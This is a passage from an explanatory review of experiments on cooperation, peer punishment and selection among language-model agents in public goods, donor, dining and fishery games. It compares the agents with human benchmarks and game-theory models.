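| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 | −0.30 | 0.04 |

Final-round contributions were lower with punishment at every size. Teo gives no standard errors, so the two smallest changes may be due to chance. In Teo's benchmark for people, punishment raises final-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens.

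That benchmark overstates how much punishment typically increases cooperation among people. The city averages that Herrmann and colleagues published imply a mean gain of only 4.3 tokens. The gain in the final round was probably larger, since contributions without punishment declined in almost every city. But in Athens and Riyadh, punishment increased cooperation no more than it did among Teo's agents. The agents also had less free-riding to correct, since without punishment they still contributed between 8 and 16 tokens in the final round, compared with 3 in the human benchmark.

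### Who receives the points

The targeting slope is a regression estimate of how much the punishment an agent receives changes with each token it contributes. A positive slope means that agents that contribute more receive more punishment, which is roughly what Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial, while a negative slope means that low contributors receive more. Assuming that Teo counts punishment in points, a slope of 0.62 means that an agent contributing all 20 tokens receives about 12 points more than an agent contributing nothing. With a slope of −0.25, it receives five points fewer.

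The slope also determines whether contributing pays. Each contributed token costs its owner 0.6 tokens net, and each point received costs 3. With a slope of s, contributing one more token therefore changes an agent's earnings by

−0.6 − 3s.

With punishment, agents using the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost about 2.5 tokens by contributing, four times the loss without punishment, yet they still contributed 10.79 tokens in the final round. For agents using the 32-billion-parameter model, punishment made contributing slightly profitable, with a gain of 0.15 tokens, but they contributed no more than they did without it. Both groups responded weakly, if at all, to the change in incentives.

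The slopes are unstable. They follow no clear trend with model size, and for the 7-billion-parameter model the slope was −0.54 in the first round but 0.54 over the whole game. Teo also found that renaming the sanction changed the slopes substantially, and calls the targeting result a secondary observation that needs replication.

### Little sign of revenge

To test for revenge, Teo correlated the punishment an agent received in one round with the punishment it gave in the next. The correlations lie between −0.13 and 0.12, so agents that had just been punished more did not consistently punish more. For the models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, the targeting slope was above 1 in the first round, before any agent had been punished. Teo concludes that these models punish conspicuous contributors reflexively. The 7-billion-parameter model is an exception, since it mostly punished low contributors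 in the first round.

The published prompts gave agents almost no basis for revenge. At the punishment stage, an agent saw only the current round's contributions, the fee and the fine. With no record of earlier rounds, it did not know whether anyone had punished it before, let alone who. People in the original experiment didn't know who had punished them either, but they could remember being punished and guess that a high contributor was responsible. One would expect a correlation near zero from agents without that memory, whether or not they would take revenge if they had it.

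The same omission may explain why punishment failed to deter. None of the contribution prompts that Teo prints mentions a punishment stage. They list the agent's earnings and everyone's earlier contributions. If Teo also used these prompts in the punishment condition, agents had no warning of fines and could notice them only as an unexplained drop in earnings.

Another weakness is that the software recorded zero punishment whenever it could not extract numbers from a model's reply, so Teo treats the measured amounts as a lower bound. False zeros scattered at random also pull the slopes and correlations towards zero, which could explain some of the apparent lack of revenge. Teo argues that this effect is small but does not report how many false zeros there were.

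### Renaming the sanction

A model might contribute less because the word "punishment" makes the game sound hostile. Teo tested this by changing only the name of the sanction, not the fee or the fine.

| Final contribution with the sanction called | Deduction | Fee | Points | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 10.79 | 9.78 | 9.34 | 11.08 |
| 7 billion | 13.59 | 16.03 | 13.07 | 12.57 |
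| 14 billion | 10.29 | 7.73 | 5.92 | 10.70 |
| 32 billion | 7.50 | 5.49 | 5.87 | 7.98 |

The harshest word, "punishment", produced the highest contributions at three of the four sizes and the lowest at the other. Teo infers that the sanction's cost, rather than its name, makes contributions fall.

The figures support only half of that inference. The sanction's name made a difference of up to 4.8 tokens, more than twice the largest effect of punishment itself, although the differences did not match how harsh the words were. The main results match the "deduction" column. Had Teo used "fee" instead, the 7-billion model would have contributed slightly more with the sanction (16.03 tokens) than without it (15.56). The prices were the same throughout, so this test cannot show that they caused the decline, which would require changing the size of the fee or the fine.

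### A fixed level of play

Teo explains the models' general behaviour with level-k theory, which ranks players by how many steps of reasoning they take about each other. A level-0 player chooses without any strategy, and each higher-level player gives the best reply to players one level below. In a game where the guess closest to two-thirds of the average wins, a level-0 guess of 50 leads to a guess of 33 at level 1 and 22 at level 2, and the guesses approach zero as the level rises.

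Teo proposes that a model's size sets its level, and that the model picks this level from the general type of game and holds it in every round. The guessing game only loosely supports the claim about size. Guesses tended to fall as the models grew to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion-parameter model guessed 44.44 at every temperature, which is closer to level 0 than to level 1.

The proposal could explain why punishment failed, because a player who never adjusts would not learn from fines. However, Teo keeps the punishment results separate from the proposal, and contributions are not completely fixed, since they drop by about 2 tokens when punishment becomes available.

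Most of the evidence comes from the game without punishment. Contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round in the St. Gallen group, Teo's human comparison, but rose on average by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round in models of every size. The larger models did adjust their contributions when the prompt told them what to expect from the others. For each extra token the others were expected to contribute, the 32-billion-parameter model added 0.47 to 0.70 of its own, close to the range of 0.5 to 0.7 for people who cooperate on condition that others do.

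Agents' contributions can stay steady even when each agent responds to the others. Suppose every agent contributes 4 tokens plus 0.6 times the others' average. Once all four contribute 10, the rule gives 4 + 6 = 10, so contributions stay there. Human groups usually contain some free-riders, and the others gradually contribute less in response, but four copies of one model have no such differences to react to.

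The horizon tests, which compared games with and without a fixed end, are more informative. Only the 32-billion-parameter model contributed differently in the two cases. It gave between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens more when each round had an 80 percent chance of leading to another than when the prompt announced ten rounds, even though the open-ended game lasts only five rounds on average. In the announced last round, it kept to its usual contribution at every temperature but one, and Teo treats the exception as noise. Both results fit Teo's account, but the models had to answer with only a number, so they had little opportunity to work through the consequences of a last round first.

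### Agents with lessons from earlier games

A larger Qwen 2.5 model did reason about the last round when it had to explain its choices. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) built each group from four different models: Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. The payoffs and prices were the same as Teo's. The agents knew the game would last ten rounds and saw everyone's past contributions and punishments. They were instructed to maximise their own score and to reason step by step.

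In the tenth round of one game, the Qwen agent noted that the others had punished it heavily although it had contributed about as much as the average. It reasoned that with no rounds left, it should contribute nothing. Madmoun and Lahlou describe such final-round collapses as common in all their conditions. Smaller model size or the prompts may therefore explain why the models in Teo's experiment could not anticipate an ending.

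Madmoun and Lahlou mainly tested whether a curriculum of simpler games would teach agents to cooperate. In the full curriculum, the agents first played a two-player prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. They then played a four-player version and a short public goods game without punishment. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a short strategic lesson from the logs, and the software added it to the agents' next prompts without changing the models themselves.

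| Preparation for the punishment game | Average earnings over ten rounds |
|---|---|
| None | 211.7 |
| Short public goods game only | 199.0 |
| All three games, random order | 182.0 |
| All three games, full curriculum | 153.6 |

Agents earned less with more preparation. The lessons caused the drop, since groups that played the same games but received bland advice such as "Consider your options carefully" earned 251.1 tokens. Claude's lessons recommended defecting from the first round. This was reasonable advice for the three-round games they described, but agents applied it to a longer game in which they could punish defectors.

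Madmoun and Lahlou do not report how often agents punished each other, but the earnings imply a minimum. Without punishment, an agent that contributes nothing keeps 200 tokens over ten rounds, and contributions can only raise the group's average, so an average below 200 means that agents punished. Each token spent on punishment reduces the group's total earnings by 4 tokens, including the token spent. Full-curriculum agents must therefore have spent an average of at least 11.6 tokens each on punishment, or more than one per round.

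The agents gave varied reasons for punishing or holding back. One DeepSeek agent punished a player who had contributed 10 tokens when the others had contributed between 12 and 15, because it considered paying 1 token to fine the player 3 a worthwhile investment. A Qwen agent decided that spending 10 tokens to take 30 from the lowest contributor was not worth it. A Mixtral agent refrained because punishment might start a cycle of retaliation.

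Punishment cost agents more than twice as much when they could exchange one-word messages before contributing. With messages, contributions rose from 48 to 71 percent of the endowment, but average earnings fell from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens. If no one had punished, average earnings would have been about 258 tokens without messages and 285 with them, so punishment cost each agent about 1.8 tokens per round without messages and 3.9 with them. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that agents who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment.

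These estimates depend on the published figures, some of which are inconsistent. For example, with the multiplier raised from 1.6 to 4, the paper reports full contributions and average earnings of 480 tokens, which it calls optimal, but full contributions over ten rounds should pay 800.

### Other and newer models

Punishment also backfires in model families other than Qwen 2.5. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran almost the same ten-round game with twelve models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. Final-round contributions fell in four of the nine models with enough data for a comparison, by up to 53 percent of the endowment. They fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment, and did not change in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, which never punished.

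Bin Tareaf interprets this as groups of models responding to punishment in the opposite way to human groups. Causation could also run the other way, with falling contributions provoking more punishment. Some models also had little or no room to improve, because without punishment Qwen3-8B already contributed its whole endowment in the final round, and Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 contributed at least 97 percent of theirs.

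Differences in set-up between the two experiments changed the results by more than any effect of punishment that Teo measured. Without punishment, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model ended at 15.56 tokens in Teo's version of the game and 9.6 in Bin Tareaf's. The 14-billion-parameter model ended at 12.47 and 15.8, respectively.

Much newer models gave the opposite result. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna, in groups of four over five rounds. Punishment raised average final-round contributions for every model. The mean gain grew from about 7 percent of the endowment in the first round to about 35 percent in the last. Of the 40 comparisons, 36 favoured punishment and four showed no difference. In one example, contributions fell from 46 percent to zero without punishment, but rose from 49 to 56 percent with it and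 stayed there. The agents punished at the start and then no longer needed to, much like the people in Fehr and Gächter's more successful groups.

The age of the models is an obvious explanation, but the experiments also differed in other ways. Zheng and colleagues gave each agent a personality, age range and education level from a survey of real people, so their groups were more varied than four identical copies. Contributions in the example collapsed without punishment, so there was a decline for punishment to prevent. Five rounds are too few to show whether the gain lasts, and because the researchers scored only contributions, the groups may have lost more to punishment than they gained. The results of such simulations also depend on phrasing. Across all 30 experiments in their benchmark, rewording the instruction that assigns agents their roles moved one model's agreement with human findings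 between 0.22 and 0.59, on a scale from −1 to 1.

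## Punishment when successful strategies are copied

In these experiments, an agent that loses tokens by punishing can usually keep playing because nobody replaces it. But if users drop agents that earn little and copy those that earn more, second-order free-riders, which cooperate but don't spend tokens on punishing, should gradually displace punishers, and then nothing deters free-riding. Two experiments with language models let successful strategies spread. The models wrote their own strategies in the first experiment, and the researchers assigned them in the second.

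### A donor game over ten generations

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) uses a donor game with 12 agents. Each round, the software pairs the agents at random and makes one of each pair the donor. The donor gives up any amount of its resources, and the recipient gets twice that amount. Agents start with 10 units and alternate between the two roles for 12 rounds, without knowing the number of rounds in advance.

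Vallinder and Hughes measure cooperation by the agents' average final resources, which magnifies small differences in generosity because donations compound. If nobody gives, the average stays at 10 units. It reaches about 394 if every donor always gives half of its resources, about 931 if every donor gives 60 percent, and a maximum of 30,720 if every donor gives everything.

A donor sees the recipient's current resources and a short record of past donations. If the recipient is A, the record includes the share of its resources that A gave when it was last the donor, and who received it. If B received it, the record also includes what B donated in the round before, and it goes back one more step in the same way. The donor can therefore judge A less harshly for giving little to a stingy partner than for giving little to a generous one, a distinction that matters in theories of reputation.

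The pairings were meant to prevent any two agents from meeting twice, but with 12 agents and 12 rounds some repeats are unavoidable. The prompts don't list each agent's own past encounters, however, so agents are very unlikely to have acted on personal favours or grudges.

Before the first round, each agent writes its strategy in one sentence, which the software repeats in every later prompt. After the game, the six agents with the most resources survive and six new ones replace the rest. The new agents read the survivors' strategies and final scores and are told to adapt this advice into their own strategies. Each generation plays the game twice and the software averages the scores, so that survival does not depend on who receives the last donation. Vallinder and Hughes ran five simulations of ten generations each with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, which newer models have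 long since replaced.

In a second version, the donor can also spend x units to take 2x from the recipient, and is warned in the prompt that others may do the same to it. This fine uses up the donor's units and mostly benefits the recipient's later partners, whereas withholding a donation already penalises the recipient and leaves the donor richer. Because survival depends on rank, the recipient's loss offsets a little of the donor's. Spending x lowers the average of the other 11 agents by 2x/11, so the donor still falls behind that average by 9x/11. It gains only if the recipient happens to be a close rival for the sixth surviving place.

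### Results with and without fines

| | Final resources over ten generations, no punishment | Effect of adding punishment | Encounters with a punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Rose in three of five runs | Higher, with more runs improving | 0.06% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Little lasting change, several runs rose and then crashed | Substantially lower | 14.29% |
| GPT-4o | Fell slightly in all five runs | Little change | 1.65% |

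The paper plots these effects without giving numbers. It describes Claude's resources as "somewhat" higher in the text, but a caption describes the increase as substantial.

Actual fines can hardly explain the gain, whatever its size. Six pairs met in each of 12 rounds, twice per generation, over ten generations and five runs, for a total of 7,200 encounters. Claude agents punished in 0.06 percent of these, or about four times. The threat alone may have worked, as it eventually did in the long human games, since the prompt told every agent that others could punish it. But a threat costs nothing if nobody carries it out, so selection had almost no punishers to eliminate. The Claude result therefore leaves open whether agents that pay to punish can survive selection.

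Chance is another possible explanation, because the runs varied so much. In the two Claude runs without punishment where cooperation failed, first-generation agents donated 44 and 47 percent of their resources on average. In the three where it succeeded, they donated 50, 53 and 54 percent. Vallinder and Hughes suggest a population that starts below some threshold is bound to end in mutual defection. Five runs are weak evidence for a threshold, but if there is one, the punishment option may have helped only because the extra sentences in the prompt led agents to write slightly more generous first strategies, and one or two runs that started more generously by chance would have had the same effect.

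Gemini agents punished in one encounter out of seven. Each unit they spent on a fine destroyed three of the fined agent's units, and units destroyed early could no longer be donated and doubled. Vallinder and Hughes say these agents punished too much. They suggest that a model whose training favours cooperation will also use punishment well, and that a model which cannot sustain cooperation by refusing to donate is unlikely to do better with fines. This fits the three models, but it doesn't explain why Gemini agents punished so often. Vallinder and Hughes also do not report whether the agents fined were stingy or generous.

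Gemini was also the only model whose agents punished often enough for selection to make much difference. A falling rate of punishment across generations would have indicated that punishers were dying out. Vallinder and Hughes give only one overall rate per model, so their results don't show whether this happened, even for Gemini.

### Selection or biased rewriting

Selection's contribution to the rise in Claude's cooperation is uncertain even without fines. In the best run for each model, the average share donated rose by 4.35 percent per generation for Claude and 1.23 percent for Gemini, and fell by 1.65 percent for GPT-4o. Vallinder and Hughes consider three reasons for the difference. Claude agents started out more generous, though only slightly more so than Gemini agents. They may also have been better at withholding donations from free-riders, so that generous agents survived more often.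 Selection favoured increasingly generous agents in six generations of the best Claude run and only two of the best GPT-4o run, but Vallinder and Hughes call this effect quite weak.

The third possibility is that Claude makes a strategy more generous whenever it rewrites one, regardless of which agents survive. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. In the paper's example strategies, Claude's opening donation rises from 40 percent in the first generation to 62 percent in the tenth, while GPT-4o's falls from 20 to 6 percent. The later Claude strategy is also far more elaborate. It sharply cuts donations to anyone who gave less than 24 percent, and it raises donations in the final 14 percent of rounds, which an agent that doesn't know the length of the game can't identify.

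An experimenter can measure this bias by replacing agents at random instead of by score. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) did this in an arithmetic experiment that involved no cooperation or punishment. Populations of 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents answered multiplication and subtraction problems for 25 rounds, and agents with rewritten copies of successful prompts replaced those that went bankrupt. When wrong answers cost money, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent. In the control, the software removed two agents at random each round and copied the prompts of others at random, and accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 percent.

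The rise in the control was not statistically significant across ten runs, but it was about half as large as the rise under selection. If rewriting has a similar effect on generosity, the curves for Claude and GPT-4o could diverge considerably without any selection for cooperation.

### Punishing those who do not punish

In the donor game, an agent that left punishment to others risked little. The example prompt lists only past donations, so if the punishment version used the same record, later donors could not tell who had punished. Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, analysed a mathematical model in which players know who has punished and can act on it. Their "moralists" cooperate and punish both defectors and players who fail to punish.

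Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, write out the payoffs for this kind of punishment. If one ignores mistakes, they come down to two conditions. Suppose that cooperating costs c, and that each punishment costs the punisher a fee k and the target a fine f. In a group with r punishers, a defector saves c but loses rf, so cooperating pays when

rf > c.

If m players have defected, punishing all of them costs mk. A player who doesn't bother loses sf, where s is the number of players who punish non-punishers. Punishing therefore pays when

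sf > mk.

When s is zero, this condition never holds, and second-order free-riders do better than punishers. With a fee of 1 and a fine of 3, a single player who punishes non-punishers makes it worthwhile for everyone else to punish up to two defectors. If 19 players have defected, seven such players are needed. Punishing non-punishers is therefore much more effective once most of the group already cooperates, while a player who does it alone among defectors mostly pays fees.

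Players who punish non-punishers also pay fees, so they would do better to leave that task to someone else. Boyd and Richerson address this by applying the same rule at every level, so that a player who spares a non-punisher also becomes a target. Henrich and Boyd accept the logic but doubt that people really punish through an endless series of such levels.

They propose that people also tend to copy whatever most others do. When nearly everyone cooperates, punishers rarely have to punish anyone, so they earn only slightly less than second-order free-riders. A weak tendency to follow the majority is then enough to keep punishment common. At the same prices, and if players fail to do what they intend 5 percent of the time, copying the majority needs a weight of only about 1.7 percent relative to copying the successful. To sustain cooperation without punishment, the weight would have to exceed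 50 percent. Vallinder and Hughes's new agents could have been influenced by both the majority and the most successful, since they saw the strategies and scores of all six survivors.

Neither condition depends on how much cooperation benefits the group, because defectors receive their share of that benefit anyway. The same fines could therefore keep players following a burdensome custom that helps nobody, or one that harms the whole group, which is the "anything else" in Boyd and Richerson's title. The review *Punishment* (2019) notes that theorists have stressed this point, whereas researchers on cooperation have mostly studied punishment as a way to promote cooperation. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (2017) reports an experiment in which punishment among people supported harmful norms, and gives norms of sexual purity as a real-world example. In a group of agents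 that all punish non-punishers, an agent that objects to a harmful rule is punished both for breaking it and for refusing to enforce it.

### Eight diners

Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, tested Boyd and Richerson's strategies on agents using Llama 3 70B. Eight agents dine in two groups of four, and each group splits its bill equally. Ordering the budget meal counts as cooperating and ordering the premium meal as defecting, because the rest of the group pays most of the extra cost. After the meal, agents can punish defectors by scolding them, and can then scold those who failed to punish.

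The researchers gave each agent one of four strategies in its prompt:

- Easy-going cooperators always cooperate and never punish.
- Cooperator-punishers always cooperate and punish defectors.
- Moralists also punish non-punishers, and anyone who fails to punish a non-punisher.
- Reluctant cooperators defect until someone punishes them, and then cooperate for good without punishing anyone.

A group with one agent of each kind shows how this is supposed to work. The reluctant cooperator orders the premium meal, and both the cooperator-punisher and the moralist punish it. The moralist then punishes the easy-going cooperator for doing nothing and the cooperator-punisher for letting that pass. With a fee of 1 and a fine of 3, the moralist loses 3 units, the easy-going cooperator 3, the cooperator-punisher 4 and the reluctant cooperator 6. With a fine of 6, the moralist still loses 3, but the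 others lose 6, 7 and 12. If a second cooperator-punisher replaced the moralist, the easy-going cooperator would lose nothing and do better than both punishers. A moralist does better than the easy-going cooperator only if the fine is more than three times the fee, because the moralist pays three fees.

After each meal, every agent compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen agent and may switch to that agent's strategy. The probability that A copies B is

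1 / (1 + e^−(π_B − π_A)),

where π is an agent's payoff. If B is ahead by 3 units, A copies it with a probability of 95 percent, and if B is ahead by 1, with 73 percent. If they are level, the probability is 50 percent.

Warnakulasuriya and colleagues ran six simulations of ten meals each, one for every combination of two starting mixes and three ways of setting the penalties.

| Starting mix | Sizes left to the model | Fee 1, fine 3 | Fee 1, fine 6 |
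|---|---|---|---|
| 3 moralists, 2 cooperator-punishers, 2 reluctant, 1 easy-going | Reluctant cooperators take over by the second meal | Moralists and cooperator-punishers coexist | Moralists take over quickly |
| 2 moralists, 2 cooperator-punishers, 3 reluctant, 1 easy-going | Reluctant cooperators dominate | Moralists take over | Moralists and cooperator-punishers keep trading places |

When the prompt stated no penalty sizes, Llama had to choose its own to calculate the agents' payoffs. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues infer that it chose penalties too small to make defecting unprofitable. They don't report the sizes, so this result is mainly a warning that a rule to punish may achieve little if nobody specifies the penalty. The published curves also don't show how much cooperation remained, because they count strategies rather than meals ordered, and a reluctant cooperator orders the budget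 meal once someone has punished it.

With stated penalties, the reluctant cooperators disappeared or dwindled in all four simulations, as Boyd and Richerson's theory predicts for large fines. The evidence for moralists is much weaker, because they took over at the higher fine in one mix and at the lower fine in the other. Once everyone cooperates and nobody fails to punish, moralists and cooperator-punishers earn the same, so chance decides each comparison between them. With only eight agents, a few such comparisons can give one strategy the whole population. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues attribute the shifts between the two strategies to chance, which may also explain the two takeovers.

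The choice of strategies also favoured cooperation. None of the four keeps defecting after punishment or retaliates against a punisher. Agents could copy only strategies that another agent still held, so once the reluctant cooperators had gone, no free-rider could reappear, and the punishers' ability to keep one out was not tested.

These simulations show little about how Llama would behave on its own, because the researchers wrote the strategies and a formula decided who copied whom. The model only had to follow instructions and work out payoffs. Its meal choices always matched the assigned strategy, even for an agent whose description as a keen morning runner gave it a reason to want the premium meal, and it punished the right agents very reliably. This suggests that developers can get agents to punish non-punishers by instructing them to, even with a 2024 model. Designs like Vallinder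 and Hughes's, in which the models write the strategies, are better suited to testing whether agents would adopt such a rule on their own.

### Newer models under selection

Nobody appears to have repeated the punishment version of Vallinder and Hughes's experiment with newer models. Two studies from 2026 tested newer models under selection but without fines, which gives a rough idea of how much punishment would have to accomplish.

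In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash write strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. For each of three prompt styles, each model wrote 25 strategies with each of three attitudes (aggressive, cooperative and neutral). In simulated populations of 12, the attitudes with higher payoffs then spread until only one was left.

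When all three attitudes started with equal numbers, the cooperative one won most often in ten of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and the aggressive one never won more than 27 percent of the time. Cooperation did worse when eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive and a tenth of all moves went wrong at random. Aggression won 52 to 77 percent of those simulations, close to the 67 percent expected if earnings made no difference to the outcome.

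GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models, whereas GPT-4o came last in the donor game. Vallinder and Hughes's ranking of developers is therefore a poor guide to current models, though the two games also differ. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can penalise a partner by defecting in the next round, without a fee or a third party.

This kind of retaliation works less well in larger groups, where defecting in response to one free-rider also hurts everyone else. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who send agents into 20-round games. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote the agents' strategies, under either a selfish or a collective instruction. Over 2,000 generations, users copied each other's choice of model and instruction, using the same formula as the diners.

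In a public goods game with groups of four, 40 percent of users ended up with the collective instruction, and total payoffs reached 65 percent of the range between the worst and best possible outcomes. In groups of 64, only 11 percent of users ended up with that instruction, and payoffs reached 4 percent of the range. In a common-pool resource game, payoffs fell from 91 percent of the range in groups of four to 15 percent in groups of 64.

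Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups do better because some of them by chance contain only cooperators, who then earn so much that others copy them. In the public goods game, however, they kept the multiplier at 2 for groups of both 4 and 64, so a contributor got back half of each unit in the smaller groups but only about 3 percent in the larger ones. Part of the collapse in the larger groups therefore probably came from the stronger temptation to free-ride.

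## Peer punishment and a voted norm in a shared fishery

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) let ten agents fish in one lake, fine each other, learn from richer peers and vote on a common rule. Their runs last up to 50 rounds, apparently the longest of any experiment in which language models can fine each other. The longer games that Gächter, Renner and Sefton ran with people also lasted 50 rounds.

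### The lake

Each agent i chooses an effort e_i between 0 and 1. Its catch is

h_i = α e_i R,

where R is the number of fish in the lake and α is the share of them that one agent catches at full effort. The same effort therefore brings in less as the lake empties. If R⁺ fish remain after everyone has fished, the next round starts with

R⁺ + r R⁺ (1 − R⁺/K)

fish. K is the most the lake can hold, which is 300, and r is the growth rate. Gupta and colleagues call the setting rich when r is 0.6 and harsh when it is 0.2.

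In GovSim, the fish double every month up to a limit. In this fishery, they grow back fastest when the lake is half full, by rK/4 fish per round. That is 45 fish in the rich setting and 15 in the harsh one, so ten agents can indefinitely catch at most 4.5 fish each per round in the rich setting and 1.5 in the harsh one.

Agents eat c fish per round and save the rest. An agent's savings P_i change to

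P_i + h_i − c − γB_i − βV_i,

where γ is the fee and β the fine. B_i is 1 if the agent punished someone in that round and V_i is 1 if someone punished it; otherwise they are 0. An agent whose savings fall below zero starves and leaves the game.

Gupta and colleagues measure survival time as the number of rounds until the fish stock collapses or the first agent starves. A short survival time can mean that greedy agents emptied the lake, but it can also mean that an overly cautious agent caught too little to eat, or that a fine starved an agent that had caught enough. In the harsh setting, no group can last indefinitely if agents have to eat more than 1.5 fish per round, however well they cooperate. The published parameters include neither c nor the agents' initial savings, so it is unclear how long a perfectly managed group could have survived.

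### One round in numbers

Gupta and colleagues first ran the game with rule-based agents, simple programs that follow fixed formulas. Their paper doesn't give a value for α either, so suppose that α is 0.04, c is 3, the rich lake holds 200 fish, and the group's current norm is a cap of 5 fish per agent.

The agents fish first. Nine of them choose an effort of 0.5 and catch 0.04 × 0.5 × 200 = 4 fish each, while the tenth chooses full effort and catches 8. After eating, the nine have each saved 1 fish and the tenth has saved 5. The catch leaves 156 fish, which grow back to about 201, so the lake can support one greedy agent. If all ten fished at full effort, the stock would be 163 at the start of the next round and would keep shrinking.

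Then each agent picks a peer at random and inspects it with some probability. If the peer has caught more than the cap, the agent punishes it with some probability. The standard fine is 10 fish, so a fined overfisher ends the round 5 fish poorer instead of 5 richer, and starves if it had fewer than 5 in savings. The fine is the same however many peers punish the agent, unlike in the four-player public goods game, where punishment points from several players add up.

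Suppose every agent inspects the peer it picks and punishes half of the violations it finds. Each of the nine others then has a 1 in 18 chance of punishing the overfisher, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (17/18)⁹, or about 40 percent. The expected fine is about 4 fish, roughly what the overfisher gained by choosing full effort over half. With a fine of 14 fish, which Gupta and colleagues also tried, the expected fine rises to about 5.6 fish, more than the overfisher gained.

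Next, each agent compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen peer and may copy the peer's strategy. The formula is the one Warnakulasuriya and colleagues used for their diners, with an extra factor for how strongly payoffs count. An overfisher that escapes punishment is richer than the others, so they tend to copy its level of effort. If someone fines it, that level of effort tends to die out.

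Finally, every agent proposes a cap for the next round, and the median proposal becomes the new norm. If nine agents propose 5 fish and the tenth proposes 8, the cap stays at 5.

This game hardly tests whether second-order free-riders, who leave the punishing to others, displace punishers. Gupta and colleagues describe punishment as costly and include a fee in the payoff formula, but their parameter list sets the fee at 0, so a punisher earns as much as a second-order free-rider. Agents also copy only a peer's effort, tendency to inspect others and preferred cap, not its tendency to punish.

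### What the language models know

For language models, prompts replace most of these formulas. Each agent starts with a one-sentence personal strategy, either altruistic ("Preserve the lake for future generations") or selfish ("Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant"). The fishing prompt includes the number of fish the agent has to eat, the rule that it dies if its payoff becomes negative, the agent's strategy, and the community's shared policy. It also refers to the other villagers' efforts and total payoffs. The agent replies with its effort.

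The punishment prompt gives the agent the fee and the fine, and the agent answers with the ID number of one villager to punish, or "N/A" for nobody. The agent then rewrites its personal strategy, proposes a policy for the community and votes on all the proposals. The software copies the winning text word for word into the next round's prompts.

These agents judge for themselves, without a formula, whether someone has broken the policy, so they can also punish a villager who has followed it. They can read how richer villagers fished and change their own strategy accordingly, rather than copying strategies by formula.

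The prompts leave out the catch and regrowth equations. Gupta and colleagues argue that models may already have learned from their training data how to cooperate in games with stated payoffs, so they wanted the agents to discover the consequences by playing. Agents know exactly what a fine costs but have to work out how much overfishing earns them and how it affects the lake. The fishing and voting prompts don't mention the length of the game, so agents have no announced last round in which to fish without restraint.

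The fishing prompt also asks for a single number without an explanation. A conventional model therefore has to answer without working anything out in writing, while a reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1 can first work through the problem in its chain of thought. This could give reasoning models a large advantage in a game where agents have to infer how the lake works, even if they are no more willing to cooperate.

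### Survival by model

Gupta and colleagues tested seven models in both settings. All seven are now well behind current models. For each model, some groups started with only altruistic strategies, some with only selfish ones and some with an even mix. Each combination had ten runs.

In the rich setting, DeepSeek-R1 groups survived reliably longer than groups using any other model. They often reached the 50-round limit, especially when they started out selfish, so how much longer they could have lasted is unknown. The researchers set this limit for every run because of the cost and because most groups in preliminary runs had collapsed by about then. Survival times for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o groups levelled off near 30 rounds regardless of their starting strategies. GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B differed reliably from these two models, but Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-32B did not.

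In the rich setting, groups using the smaller models often survived longer when they started out selfish, because altruistic agents sometimes caught too little and starved. With the numbers from the example round, an agent fishing at an effort of 0.2 catches only 2.4 fish even from a full lake, fewer than the 3 it has to eat. Restraint therefore helps the group only up to a point, unlike in a public goods game, where contributing more always benefits the group.

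The same problem may have affected Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. Once their catches settled, groups using these models harvested less than DeepSeek-R1 groups, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to a more conservative or altruistic bias. If so, some of their runs may have ended because an agent starved while fish were still plentiful. The published survival times don't distinguish runs that ended in starvation from runs that ended with an empty lake.

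The example policies that Gupta and colleagues print from the rich setting suggest that DeepSeek-R1 also adjusted faster. Agents running on either DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-4o began with a policy of full effort for everyone. By round 10, DeepSeek-R1 agents had voted to reduce effort to 0.6, and they kept that target until at least round 30. By round 40 they cautiously allowed up to 0.65 and wanted villagers to pay part of their earnings into a common fund for those at risk of starving. GPT-4o agents lowered their limit to 0.9 by round 10, 0.8 by round 20 and 0.6 by round 30. Gupta and colleagues write that GPT-4o kept its effort targets essentially unchanged, but in this example they fell as far as DeepSeek-R1's, 20 rounds later.

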